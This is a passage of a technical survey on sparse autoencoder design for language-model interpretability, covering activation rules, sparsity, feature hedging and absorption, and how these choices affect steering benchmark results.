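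Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace shrinkage to the two jobs of a ReLU encoder. It detects which features are present, which requires a penalty for sparsity, and it estimates how strong they are, which the penalty distorts. A Gated SAE therefore computes two scores per feature, a gate score $g_i$ and a magnitude score $r_i$:

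$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training penalizes positive gate scores, but a second reconstruction term rewards gate scores that could reconstruct the activation by themselves, so that the gates open for the features needed. The gate and magnitude scores use the same encoder directions and differ only in scale and offset, so the trained encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

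Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs produced reconstructions that were systematically too small, and that a stronger sparsity penalty made this bias worse. Gated SAEs had almost no such bias and needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. In a blinded study, human raters found the features of the two designs similarly interpretable.

Shrinkage also lowers steering strengths that are set as a multiple of a feature's largest value. In the example above, five times the maximum would be 9 for the ReLU feature and 10 for a top-k feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that scaling the values back up did not fully close the gap to Gated SAEs, which suggests that the penalty also worsens the encoder and decoder directions, a problem that a larger coefficient can't fix.

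### Opposite concepts

ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k SAEs normally have no negative feature values, so their decoders can only add positive multiples of decoder directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the set of possible reconstructions as a cone. A single feature therefore can't represent both ends of a concept with two opposite ends. For example, if a language model represents gender along one direction $h$, with male as $+h$ and female as $-h$, the SAE needs two features with opposite directions, or it leaves one end out.

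Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits concepts unnecessarily, and they propose a rule called AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ scores furthest from zero, whatever their sign. From the scores 2.0, −1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, top-2 keeps 2.0 and 1.1, while AbsTopK with $k = 2$ keeps 2.0 and −1.5. In one of their examples, a single AbsTopK feature has a positive value on "man" and a negative value on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

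They also compared how well the designs steer models toward safer behavior. HarmBench measures safety on harmful requests, and MMLU measures general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both. Difference in means finds a direction without an SAE, by comparing the average activations of labeled examples. Each cell shows the MMLU score followed by the HarmBench score.

| Model and layer | No steering | JumpReLU | Top-k | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
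|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3, 17.0 | 75.0, 79.1 | 75.2, 78.2 | 75.9, 81.3 | 75.8, 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3, 17.0 | 75.7, 78.5 | 75.0, 77.0 | 76.4, 79.0 | 76.4, 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 52.2, 19.0 | 48.8, 69.5 | 49.1, 69.8 | 51.3, 70.2 | 51.0, 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16 | 52.2, 19.0 | 48.2, 69.8 | 48.5, 70.2 | 51.0, 71.7 | 50.8, 72.0 |

AbsTopK had the highest safety score of the three SAE designs in every row. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 points for the other two. The smaller drop suggests milder side effects, but MMLU doesn't show which other concepts changed. The labeled method performed about as well as AbsTopK.

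A feature for both "man" and "woman" is arguably entangled in representation, because it carries two concepts. This is harmless for steering, since raising one end of an axis should lower the other, and the selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues doesn't count changes within a concept as side effects. The greater risk is that a feature could have unrelated concepts at its two ends, because the AbsTopK rule doesn't require the two signs to be opposites. Steering toward one concept would then suppress the other as a side effect.

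### Same rule, different recipe

SAEs with the same activation rule can still differ in training data, width, decoder constraints and other settings. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues examined how much these differences matter when a feature is removed. They used features that are active on just one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles", because these are easy to match between SAEs. They removed a feature by subtracting its contribution, $z_f d_f$, from the activation wherever the feature was active, which is the same as clamping the feature to zero and adding back the reconstruction error. They measured the damage partly by how far the feature's word then fell in the model's ranking of possible tokens.

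| Comparison | Matched pairs | Mean change in rank, top-k type | Mean change in rank, JumpReLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B | 627 | 277.7 (BatchTopK) | 195.7 (Gemma Scope) | 0.004 |
| Equal-width SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | 142 | 199.5 (top-k) | 311.0 | 0.036 |

Across the two models, removing BatchTopK features did more damage than removing Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. But the BatchTopK SAEs were also twice as wide, with 32,768 features, and were trained with a different recipe. Cho and colleagues then compared SAEs with the same width, about 18,000 features, and the same decoder settings. This time, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing top-k features. The activation rule alone therefore can't explain the result for the public SAEs.

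The reversal is limited evidence that JumpReLU features matter more in general, because it comes from one early layer and depends on the measure. Cho and colleagues also recorded the drop in the word's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability. By this measure, the top-k features had a larger effect with about 25 active features (a drop of 0.152, compared with 0.039 for the JumpReLU SAE) and a slightly smaller effect with about 100 (0.036, compared with 0.043).

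Comparing two SAEs that use the same rule gives clearer evidence that the recipe matters. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared the JumpReLU SAE from the equal-width test with the one from Gemma Scope. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, median damage was 2.06 for the equal-width SAE and 0.51 for the Gemma Scope SAE, roughly a threefold difference. At layer 12, by contrast, changing the rule made little difference to the share of single-word features, except in a Gated SAE. The share was 0.92% to 0.99% in ReLU, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 16,000 features, and 0.38% in the Gated SAE.

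All of these tests measure how a feature affects its own word. They show that this effect depends on how the SAE was trained, but they don't show whether the feature's side effects also depend on training.

### Decoder length and steering strength

Cho and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope features do less damage because their decoder directions all have length 1. But length alone shouldn't matter when removing a feature, because doubling its decoder direction and halving its value leaves the subtracted vector unchanged. Length does matter when a researcher adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction.

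The same trade-off explains why many SAEs have decoder directions of equal length. Without this constraint, training a ReLU SAE could make the values tiny and the directions very long, which would lower the penalty without making the features sparser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore fix the length at 1. Top-k training doesn't penalize the values, so it doesn't need this constraint.

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured the lengths of the feature directions they used for steering. All of them had length 1 in Gemma Scope, but in Llama Scope, which uses top-k, the lengths of 40 features ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. These features were hand-picked, apart from two random ones, so the full range in the SAE may be wider. Under the formula $x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$, a strength of $\alpha = 10$ moves the activation by 10 in Gemma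 Scope, but by 8.7 to 21.4 for these Llama Scope features. One Llama Scope feature could therefore appear to have larger side effects than another simply because its direction is longer.

Dividing the decoder direction by its length solves this problem, and Presa and de Oliveira do so:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, \frac{d_f}{\lVert d_f \rVert} .$$

Because the formula divides by decoder length, $\alpha$ is the distance the activation moves, whichever SAE the feature comes from. The researchers still needed values of 8 to 14 for the main emotion features in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 200 to 1,200 in Gemma-2-9B. They attribute this gap mainly to different decoder lengths, but the formula already removes those differences. Even without the division, lengths between 0.87 and 2.14 could not account for such a large gap. A more likely cause is that typical activations are much larger in one model than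 in the other. To compare side effects across models, researchers would need to report $\alpha$ relative to the size of the activation.

Clamping a feature to a multiple of its largest value also avoids the problem of length. A feature with a longer direction needs smaller values to make the same contribution, so the two differences cancel.

### Agreement between SAE families

If the activation rule determined what features capture, SAEs with similar rules should learn similar directions from the same data. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations, taken from a small Qwen model at several stages of reinforcement learning. In each SAE, they took the features whose activity grew the most during reinforcement learning and looked for the most similar decoder directions in the other SAEs.

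| SAEs compared | Cosine similarity of the closest directions |
|---|---|
| Top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, with each other | about 0.30 |
| ReLU and JumpReLU, with each other | 0.81 |
| Either group with the other | near the random level |
| Random directions | about 0.05 |

The top-k SAE had 32 active features per token, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs each had more than 5,000. Du and colleagues attribute the poor match between the top-k SAE and the other two to this gap in sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs can be sparser, as those in Gemma Scope are, so the result doesn't show that JumpReLU features are generally more similar to ReLU features than to top-k features.

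Even the sparse SAEs agree only modestly with each other. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so steering with the closest match from another sparse SAE would push the model in a largely different direction. The broad pattern was more stable, as reinforcement learning had strengthened features for formatting and weakened features for the content of the problems in all five designs.

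The comparison covers only the features that changed most, in one small model. But the ReLU SAEs of Mueller and colleagues were about as dense as the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs here. Their ReLU and top-k features may therefore have had little in common from the start, more because of sparsity than the activation rule.

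## How the number of active features affects the mixing of concepts

The much sparser top-k SAEs of Mueller and colleagues steered more selectively than their ReLU SAEs, which suggests that a lower L0 may give cleaner features. But an SAE can also be too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that when activations contain more concepts than the SAE has active features, features that mix concepts reconstruct the activations better than pure features do. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, so it favors the mixed features.

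### An example with two concepts

Suppose activations contain only two concepts, $a$ and $b$, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Both concepts are present on 40% of tokens, only $a$ on 10%, only $b$ on 10%, and neither on 40%. The SAE has two features but can use only one per token. A feature's value is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction.

With one pure feature per concept, the SAE perfectly reconstructs any token that has one concept or none. On a token with both, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected error is therefore $0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$.

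Now tilt each direction by an angle $\theta$ toward the other concept, so that the first feature's direction becomes $\cos\theta\,a + \sin\theta\,b$. The error falls on tokens with both concepts and rises on tokens with one:

$$E(\theta) = 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) + 0.2\,\sin^2\theta .$$

This is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 4$, which means a tilt of about 38°.

| Concepts present | Share of tokens | Error with pure features | Error with tilted features |
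|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Only one | 20% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The tilted features reconstruct far better but are worse for steering. Steering with the first tilted feature pushes $a$ by $\cos 38° \approx 0.79$ and $b$ by $\sin 38° \approx 0.62$ per unit of strength, so the side effect on $b$ is 78% as large as the intended effect on $a$.

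The expected error falls further, to 0.047, in an uneven arrangement where one feature stays pure for $b$ and the other tilts 41° from $a$ toward $b$. Steering with the tilted feature, the only one for $a$, pushes $a$ by 0.75 and $b$ by 0.66.

The example depends on limiting the number of active features for each token. The tokens contain one concept on average ($0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$), so an SAE that only has to average one active feature per token could use two where both concepts are present and none where both are absent. Pure features would then produce no error.

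### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about top-k SAEs that have no offsets and use the same directions for encoding and decoding. The first shows that mixing can lower the expected error when there are two perpendicular concepts and one active feature, as in the example. The second applies to any number of perpendicular concepts. If some inputs have more than $k$ of them, the SAE with one pure feature per concept isn't even a local minimum of the error, because an arbitrarily small tilt reduces the error.

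A small tilt helps because its benefit is proportional to its size, while its cost grows only with the square. In the example, tilting both features by 0.1 radians (about 6°) lowers the expected error by 0.079 through tokens with both concepts, and raises it by only 0.002 through tokens with one. In general, when feature $i$ tilts toward concept $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the error at first changes at the rate

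$$\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j].$$

Here $P$ is the probability that feature $i$ is active and concept $j$ is present but has no active feature of its own, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two concepts on those inputs. The rate is negative whenever $P > 0$.

Training will therefore move an SAE of this kind away from the correct features even if it starts with them. The second theorem doesn't show how far, so experiments are needed to measure that.

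### Experiments with known concepts

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from concepts they had chosen. The smaller experiment has five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two concepts on average (a true L0 of 2). One concept correlates positively with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

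A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts correctly. A second SAE had an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features. This SAE started from the correct solution, but training made it worse. The features for the four other concepts each took on part of the shared concept, but they did not mix with one another. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. Below an L0 of 1.7, the features barely resembled the true concepts.

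The larger experiment has 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11.

| L0 of the SAE | Learned features |
|---|---|
| 5 | All of them mix concepts, and those for common concepts are affected most |
| 11 | All of them match the true concepts |
| 18 | Some mix concepts, but many are still correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the true concepts, with the same limit, and its error was 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, but at this L0 the correct SAE would rank below the trained one, which mixes concepts. The better reconstruction that Gao and colleagues reported for top-k at equal sparsity is therefore not by itself evidence of cleaner features.

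If the L0 starts too low, correcting it during training doesn't fully fix the features the SAE has learned. In one run, the L0 rose from 2 to the correct 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and stayed there for another 5,000, but many features were still wrong at the end. When the L0 came down from 20 to 11 instead, the SAE learned the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that training with too few active features leads to a local minimum, where small changes no longer help even though a better solution exists. They see no comparable pull toward a particular wrong solution when the L0 starts too high.

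JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results, except that their L0 settled near the correct value on its own over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### Negative components

When the shared concept correlates negatively with the other four, the features for those four take on a negative component of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this especially harmful because most concepts in language rarely occur together. Their example is a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering toward French poetry would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the reverse of a concept's direction may not correspond to any concept.

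The second theorem doesn't account for these components, since its formula only favors a tilt toward the other concept. They probably come from the offset that the decoder adds to every reconstruction, which the theorem leaves out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested an SAE with a single feature and two concepts, where the second concept was present on 10% of inputs that contained the first and 20% of those that didn't. If the feature detects only the first concept, the best offset contains 0.2 of the second. That is 0.1 too much whenever the feature is active, so the best decoder direction subtracts 0.1 of the second concept. The trained feature did have a negative component of the second concept.

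The offset may also explain why mixing disappeared in the five-concept experiment when the correlation was zero. In that case, the missing concepts were equally common whether or not a given feature was active, so the offset alone could make up for them.

### Too many active features

A high L0 also leads to mixing, but for a different reason. Without a tight limit on active features, mixed directions can reconstruct activations as well as pure ones, which is why sparse shift autoencoders need such a limit. If the SAE in the two-concept example could use two features on every token, the directions $a - 0.5\,b$ and $b - 0.5\,a$ would also give a perfect reconstruction. Steering with the first would suppress $b$ by half as much as it raises $a$.

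In a real SAE, the same L0 may be too high for some features and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of this in Gemma-2-2B by taking the dot product of activations with decoder directions. A feature that mixes many concepts should have a moderately large dot product, positive or negative, with many unrelated activations. The values were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and clustered near zero at 200. At 750 they clustered even more tightly near zero, but a second group of large values appeared. They suspect that some features had become cleaner at this L0 while others had become more mixed.

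Unlike a BatchTopK SAE, which has a single threshold, a JumpReLU SAE can adjust to such differences because its features have separate thresholds. *SoftSAE* (2026) addresses another part of the problem by learning how many features each input needs. Its features were well separated, particularly at high sparsity, but training takes more computation.

### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

With real activations, researchers can't compare features with the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose decoder similarity, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

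$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big| .$$

Features that contain part of the same concept have more similar directions. For example, two otherwise perpendicular directions of length 1 that each contain 0.2 of a shared concept have a cosine of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Mixing should therefore raise $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-concept experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

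The differences to look for in a language model are small. Even random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0, and tested their features with sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and the probes were most accurate just above that point. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than the BatchTopK SAEs on the probing tasks.

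Most of the public SAEs in their survey have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low. This is plausible for SAEs like theirs, but it may not apply equally to all public SAEs, because the best L0 also depends on width. When they trained SAEs with only 25 features on the 50 artificial concepts, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. A Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features may therefore need a lower L0 than one with twice as many.

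Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale in *SynthSAEBench*. Their artificial data has 16,384 concepts and a true L0 of 34, while the recommended SAEs have 4,096 features. An L0 of about 25 worked well for most designs, but no SAE had an average F1 score above about 0.88 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. A well-chosen L0 therefore doesn't make features pure.

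The authors of the decoder measure are open about its limits:

- For Gemma-2-2B at layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The measure is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0 than at finding the best one.
- It doesn't always agree with probing results, especially at high L0. They recommend using both where labeled data exists.
- They studied only a few layers, and only concepts that correspond to single directions.
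- They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs and expect the results to carry over to ordinary top-k SAEs, but did not test this.

They also tried adjusting the L0 automatically during training to minimize $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked in the artificial setting but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The measure is probably less useful for SAEs trained with an orthogonality penalty, such as OrtSAE, because the penalty could keep directions apart even at the wrong L0.

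### A conjecture about poor steering

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain why SAE steering is often unpredictable. If one feature contains parts of many concepts, steering with it raises them all together, even in combinations the model never encounters in training. For example, a token can't stand for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. They did not steer with any of their SAEs, so this explanation is untested.

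They apply it to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simple baselines steered better than SAEs. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe the SAEs in that benchmark as having a high L0, and found signs that Gemma Scope SAEs with either high or low L0 can steer. The two descriptions may be compatible, because an L0 that is high for Gemma Scope could still be below 200. Even so, a low L0 may not be the reason for the benchmark's results.

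Some indirect evidence suggests that similar decoder directions affect steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature with many close neighbors among the decoder directions needed a much smaller steering strength to reach a set level of refusals than an isolated feature did. The paper explains this by saying that steering is never perfectly targeted. However, neighboring directions may belong to concepts that are actually related, so having many close neighbors doesn't prove that the L0 was wrong.

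### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

An SAE with too few features in total can also mix concepts, even if enough of them are active. Some concepts then have no feature of their own, and the features for correlated concepts partly represent them instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging, and *Sparse but Wrong* treats mixing at low L0 as a version of it.

In a simple test, an SAE with one feature was trained on two concepts, the second of which was present only when the first was. The feature represented mainly the first concept but also contained the second, at about a quarter of the strength. When the concepts were only correlated, a strong sparsity penalty could prevent positive mixing, because a feature that also responds to the second concept is active more often. The penalty did not prevent negative mixing, because that doesn't make the feature more active. With a second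 feature, the SAE learned both correlated concepts correctly, so the mixing came from having too few features, not from the correlation alone.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues add 64 new features to a trained SAE and continue training. They also continue training a copy without the additions. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, that part should move out of the old decoder direction. With $\delta_i$ as the difference between the two versions of old direction $i$, and $L$ as the number of old features, the hedging degree is

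$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big( \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{new directions})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{random directions})\rVert \Big).$$

The projection measures how much of the difference lies in the space spanned by the new directions. Subtracting the same quantity for random directions corrects for changes due to chance.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was by far the most severe in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 features. A very low L0 also made hedging worse in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did. This smaller effect is consistent with the other L0 results, because the hedging degree measures only concepts that move to the new features, whereas a low L0 also mixes concepts that already have features.

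BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than ReLU SAEs. The penalty on feature values may have protected the ReLU SAEs from positive mixing, as in the simple test. But the standard BatchTopK SAEs had 25 active features, compared with around 50 for the ReLU SAEs, so sparsity may account for part of the difference.

Chanin and colleagues added a single feature to a sparse autoencoder, and it came to track CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most in that direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. Before the addition, steering with the "rel" feature would also have pushed the model toward stylesheets. When effects are additive, a researcher can sometimes cancel such a side effect with a second feature, but a hedged concept has no feature of its own to use.

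Good reconstruction can hide the problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, stronger correlations between concepts raised the variance explained while slightly lowering the F1 scores.

### Feature absorption

A wide SAE can have separate features for a general concept and a more specific one, but the general feature may not activate everywhere its concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that activates on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with a probe for the letter is only about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter's direction.

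To test whether the model uses the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction, researchers removed the feature and measured how well the model could name the word's first letter. The effect was large, but it almost vanished when they first took that component out of the direction.

Absorption makes an SAE sparser without harming reconstruction. Let $f_1$ be the direction of a general concept and $f_2$ the direction of a specific one that never occurs without it. Without absorption, a token with both concepts needs two active features. With full absorption, the decoder directions and the conditions for activation are:

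| Feature | Active when | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | The general concept is present without the specific one | $f_1$ |
| Specific | The specific concept is present | $f_1 + f_2$ |

After absorption, a token with both concepts needs only the specific feature. In one of the paper's artificial data sets, the general concept is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. Full absorption lowers the expected sum of feature values from 0.30 to 0.25, which reduces the sparsity penalty in a ReLU SAE. If the decoder directions must have length 1, the specific feature's value has to rise to 1.41, but the expected sum still falls to 0.27. In a top-k SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

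Absorption can also be partial, leaving the general feature weakly active where it should be fully active. This may happen if the specific concept sometimes occurs alone or if the strength of the general concept varies.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU, top-k and JumpReLU designs. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place.

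With absorption, unlike hedging, the general feature's decoder direction can stay free of other concepts, so adding it should raise only the general concept. Setting the feature to zero is less reliable, because the feature is already inactive on the word "short" and zeroing it leaves "starts with S" in place there. Clamping the feature to a high value overshoots on that word, because it adds the full amount to what the "short" feature already contributes. Steering with the "short" feature may make the model favor words that start with "s" as well as the idea of shortness.

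The same study complicates the case for an L0 of 200. For detecting first letters with a single Gemma Scope feature, the best L0 was about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower L0, features missed more of the words they should detect, and at higher L0 they had more false alarms. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these numbers, which varied by letter, as optimal in general. But the layer 12 probes in *Sparse but Wrong* could combine 16 features, which may make up for false alarms in any one of them. Steering usually relies on one feature, so its best L0 could be lower than the probes suggest.

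Width involves a similar trade-off, since a wider SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smallest nested dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in training, with each counting about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. The resulting SAEs scored better than both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption stayed low. However, a single weight can't balance the two errors for every concept, because the right balance depends on how often the concept occurs.

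## Steering results when architecture and sparsity are varied separately

If L0 affects how much an SAE's features mix concepts, it should also affect how well they steer. Testing this requires SAEs that differ in L0 but share an activation rule, and a fair comparison of ReLU and top-k requires SAEs with the same L0. Mueller and colleagues' SAEs differed in both L0 and activation rule. Several larger studies vary the two separately, and in most of them neither has a large, consistent effect on steering. The researcher's choice of features matters more. However, most of these studies measure whether steering succeeds, so a side effect lowers the score only if it is bad enough to spoil the answer.

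### The AxBench steering score

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that rates the text a steered model writes, whereas Mueller and colleagues relied on probes. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a concert review, and answers it while a researcher steers it toward some concept. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept ($C$), whether it responds to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

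$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}, \qquad \text{or } 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0.$$

An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because every nonzero score is at least 1, an average of 0.13 means at most 13% of the answers scored above zero on all three ratings.

In one example from their own use of the benchmark, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then warned against drinking too much. This scored 1.5, with one point lost for fluency. When they steered with a China feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

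The benchmark's best-known result is that simple baselines steer better than SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with an SAE feature, and it also beat LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

The score covers one concept at a time, so it shows entanglement only indirectly. A feature that adds baseball to an answer and also puts the answer in the past tense can still get full marks. A low score is ambiguous too, since the feature may be weak, damage the text, or have the wrong label. The instruction rating can miss even large side effects because it measures only whether the answer is related to the instruction's topic. In another of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, the model was asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. When steered with a dinosaur feature, it suggested names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge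 gave it 2 out of 2 for following the instruction.

### Five architectures at similar levels of sparsity

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues used this score to compare 90 SAEs, one for every combination of five architectures, three models and six target L0 levels (50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820). All the SAEs have the same width, decoder directions of length 1 and the same training text.

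For each SAE, Wang and colleagues picked 100 features at random from 1,000 that a language model had described. They steered with each feature on ten instructions at six strengths, chose its best strength using five of the instructions, and scored the answers to the other five. Choosing the strength separately for each feature avoids a problem in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, where the ReLU penalty may have weakened the push toward a concept.

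The table gives the average scores that Wang and colleagues report for each architecture across the six levels of L0.

| Architecture | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.140 |
| Top-k | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.174 |
| BatchTopK | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.161 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.113 |
| Gated | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.122 |

ReLU and top-k have equal AxBench scores on Gemma-2-2B and nearly equal scores on Qwen-2.5-3B. On Gemma-2-9B, top-k scores 0.034 higher, a difference of about a quarter of the ReLU score. Mueller and colleagues found much larger gaps in selectivity, with top-k at 1.8 times the ReLU score on Gemma-2-2B and 2.9 times on Pythia-70M. Selectivity and the AxBench score measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the suspicion that much of the earlier gap came from sparsity rather than the activation rule.

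The match in sparsity is only approximate for ReLU and Gated SAEs. Wang and colleagues could set L0 directly for top-k and BatchTopK SAEs, and could train JumpReLU SAEs toward a target L0. For ReLU and Gated SAEs, they chose six penalty strengths meant to span the same range. One Gated SAE, for example, ended up with an L0 of about 72, which is between two of the target levels.

Each SAE was also tested on its own features, so the architectures were not necessarily steering toward the same concepts. Some feature descriptions are specific, such as "various forms of the word 'energy'", while others are hard to write about, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". An SAE with more vaguely described features would score lower even if its features were perfectly clean. Each number in the table comes from about 600 features with five scored answers each, so differences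 of around 0.01 are probably noise.

Top-k SAEs had a clearer advantage in an older study, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024). The study edited a model's activations while it completed sentences by choosing the right person's name. Top-k and Gated SAEs generally did best, and top-k features were almost as good for editing as features learned from labels. However, the study used a simple heuristic to choose good SAEs for editing rather than comparing the designs at equal L0, and it covers only one narrow task.

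### Choosing features by their effect on the next token

The low scores could mean that most features can't steer, whatever SAE they come from. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for features that strongly affect the model's predictions. Their measure uses the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_{(1)}, \ldots, p_{(k)}$:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}} .$$

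Wang and colleagues call $C_k$ token confidence, although a higher value means the model is less confident. The best choice was $k = 1$, which uses only the most likely token. If amplifying a feature raises that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, $\Delta C_1$ is −0.59. If the highest probability falls to 0.1 instead, $\Delta C_1$ is 1.61. They measured the change after the neutral opening "From my experience," and selected features with a large change in either direction.

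Averaged over the architectures, the steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. An existing method that selects features by output score reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, respectively. The output score is based on how much a feature promotes its own associated tokens.

The study reports that token confidence improved on the output score by 52.52% on average, but this figure is the difference in percentage points between their gains over no selection. Token confidence raised scores by about 128% on average compared with no selection, and the output score raised them by about 75%. Compared directly with the output score, token confidence did 41%, 37% and 13% better on the three models.

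The next table shows the results by architecture. Each cell gives the score after selection by output score, then the score after selection by token confidence.

| Architecture | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.206, 0.280 | 0.317, 0.364 | 0.177, 0.393 |
| Top-k | 0.310, 0.301 | 0.271, 0.325 | 0.187, 0.300 |
| BatchTopK | 0.296, 0.516 | 0.203, 0.464 | 0.369, 0.353 |
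| JumpReLU | 0.175, 0.238 | 0.400, 0.448 | 0.157, 0.258 |
| Gated | 0.177, 0.303 | 0.268, 0.395 | 0.389, 0.143 |

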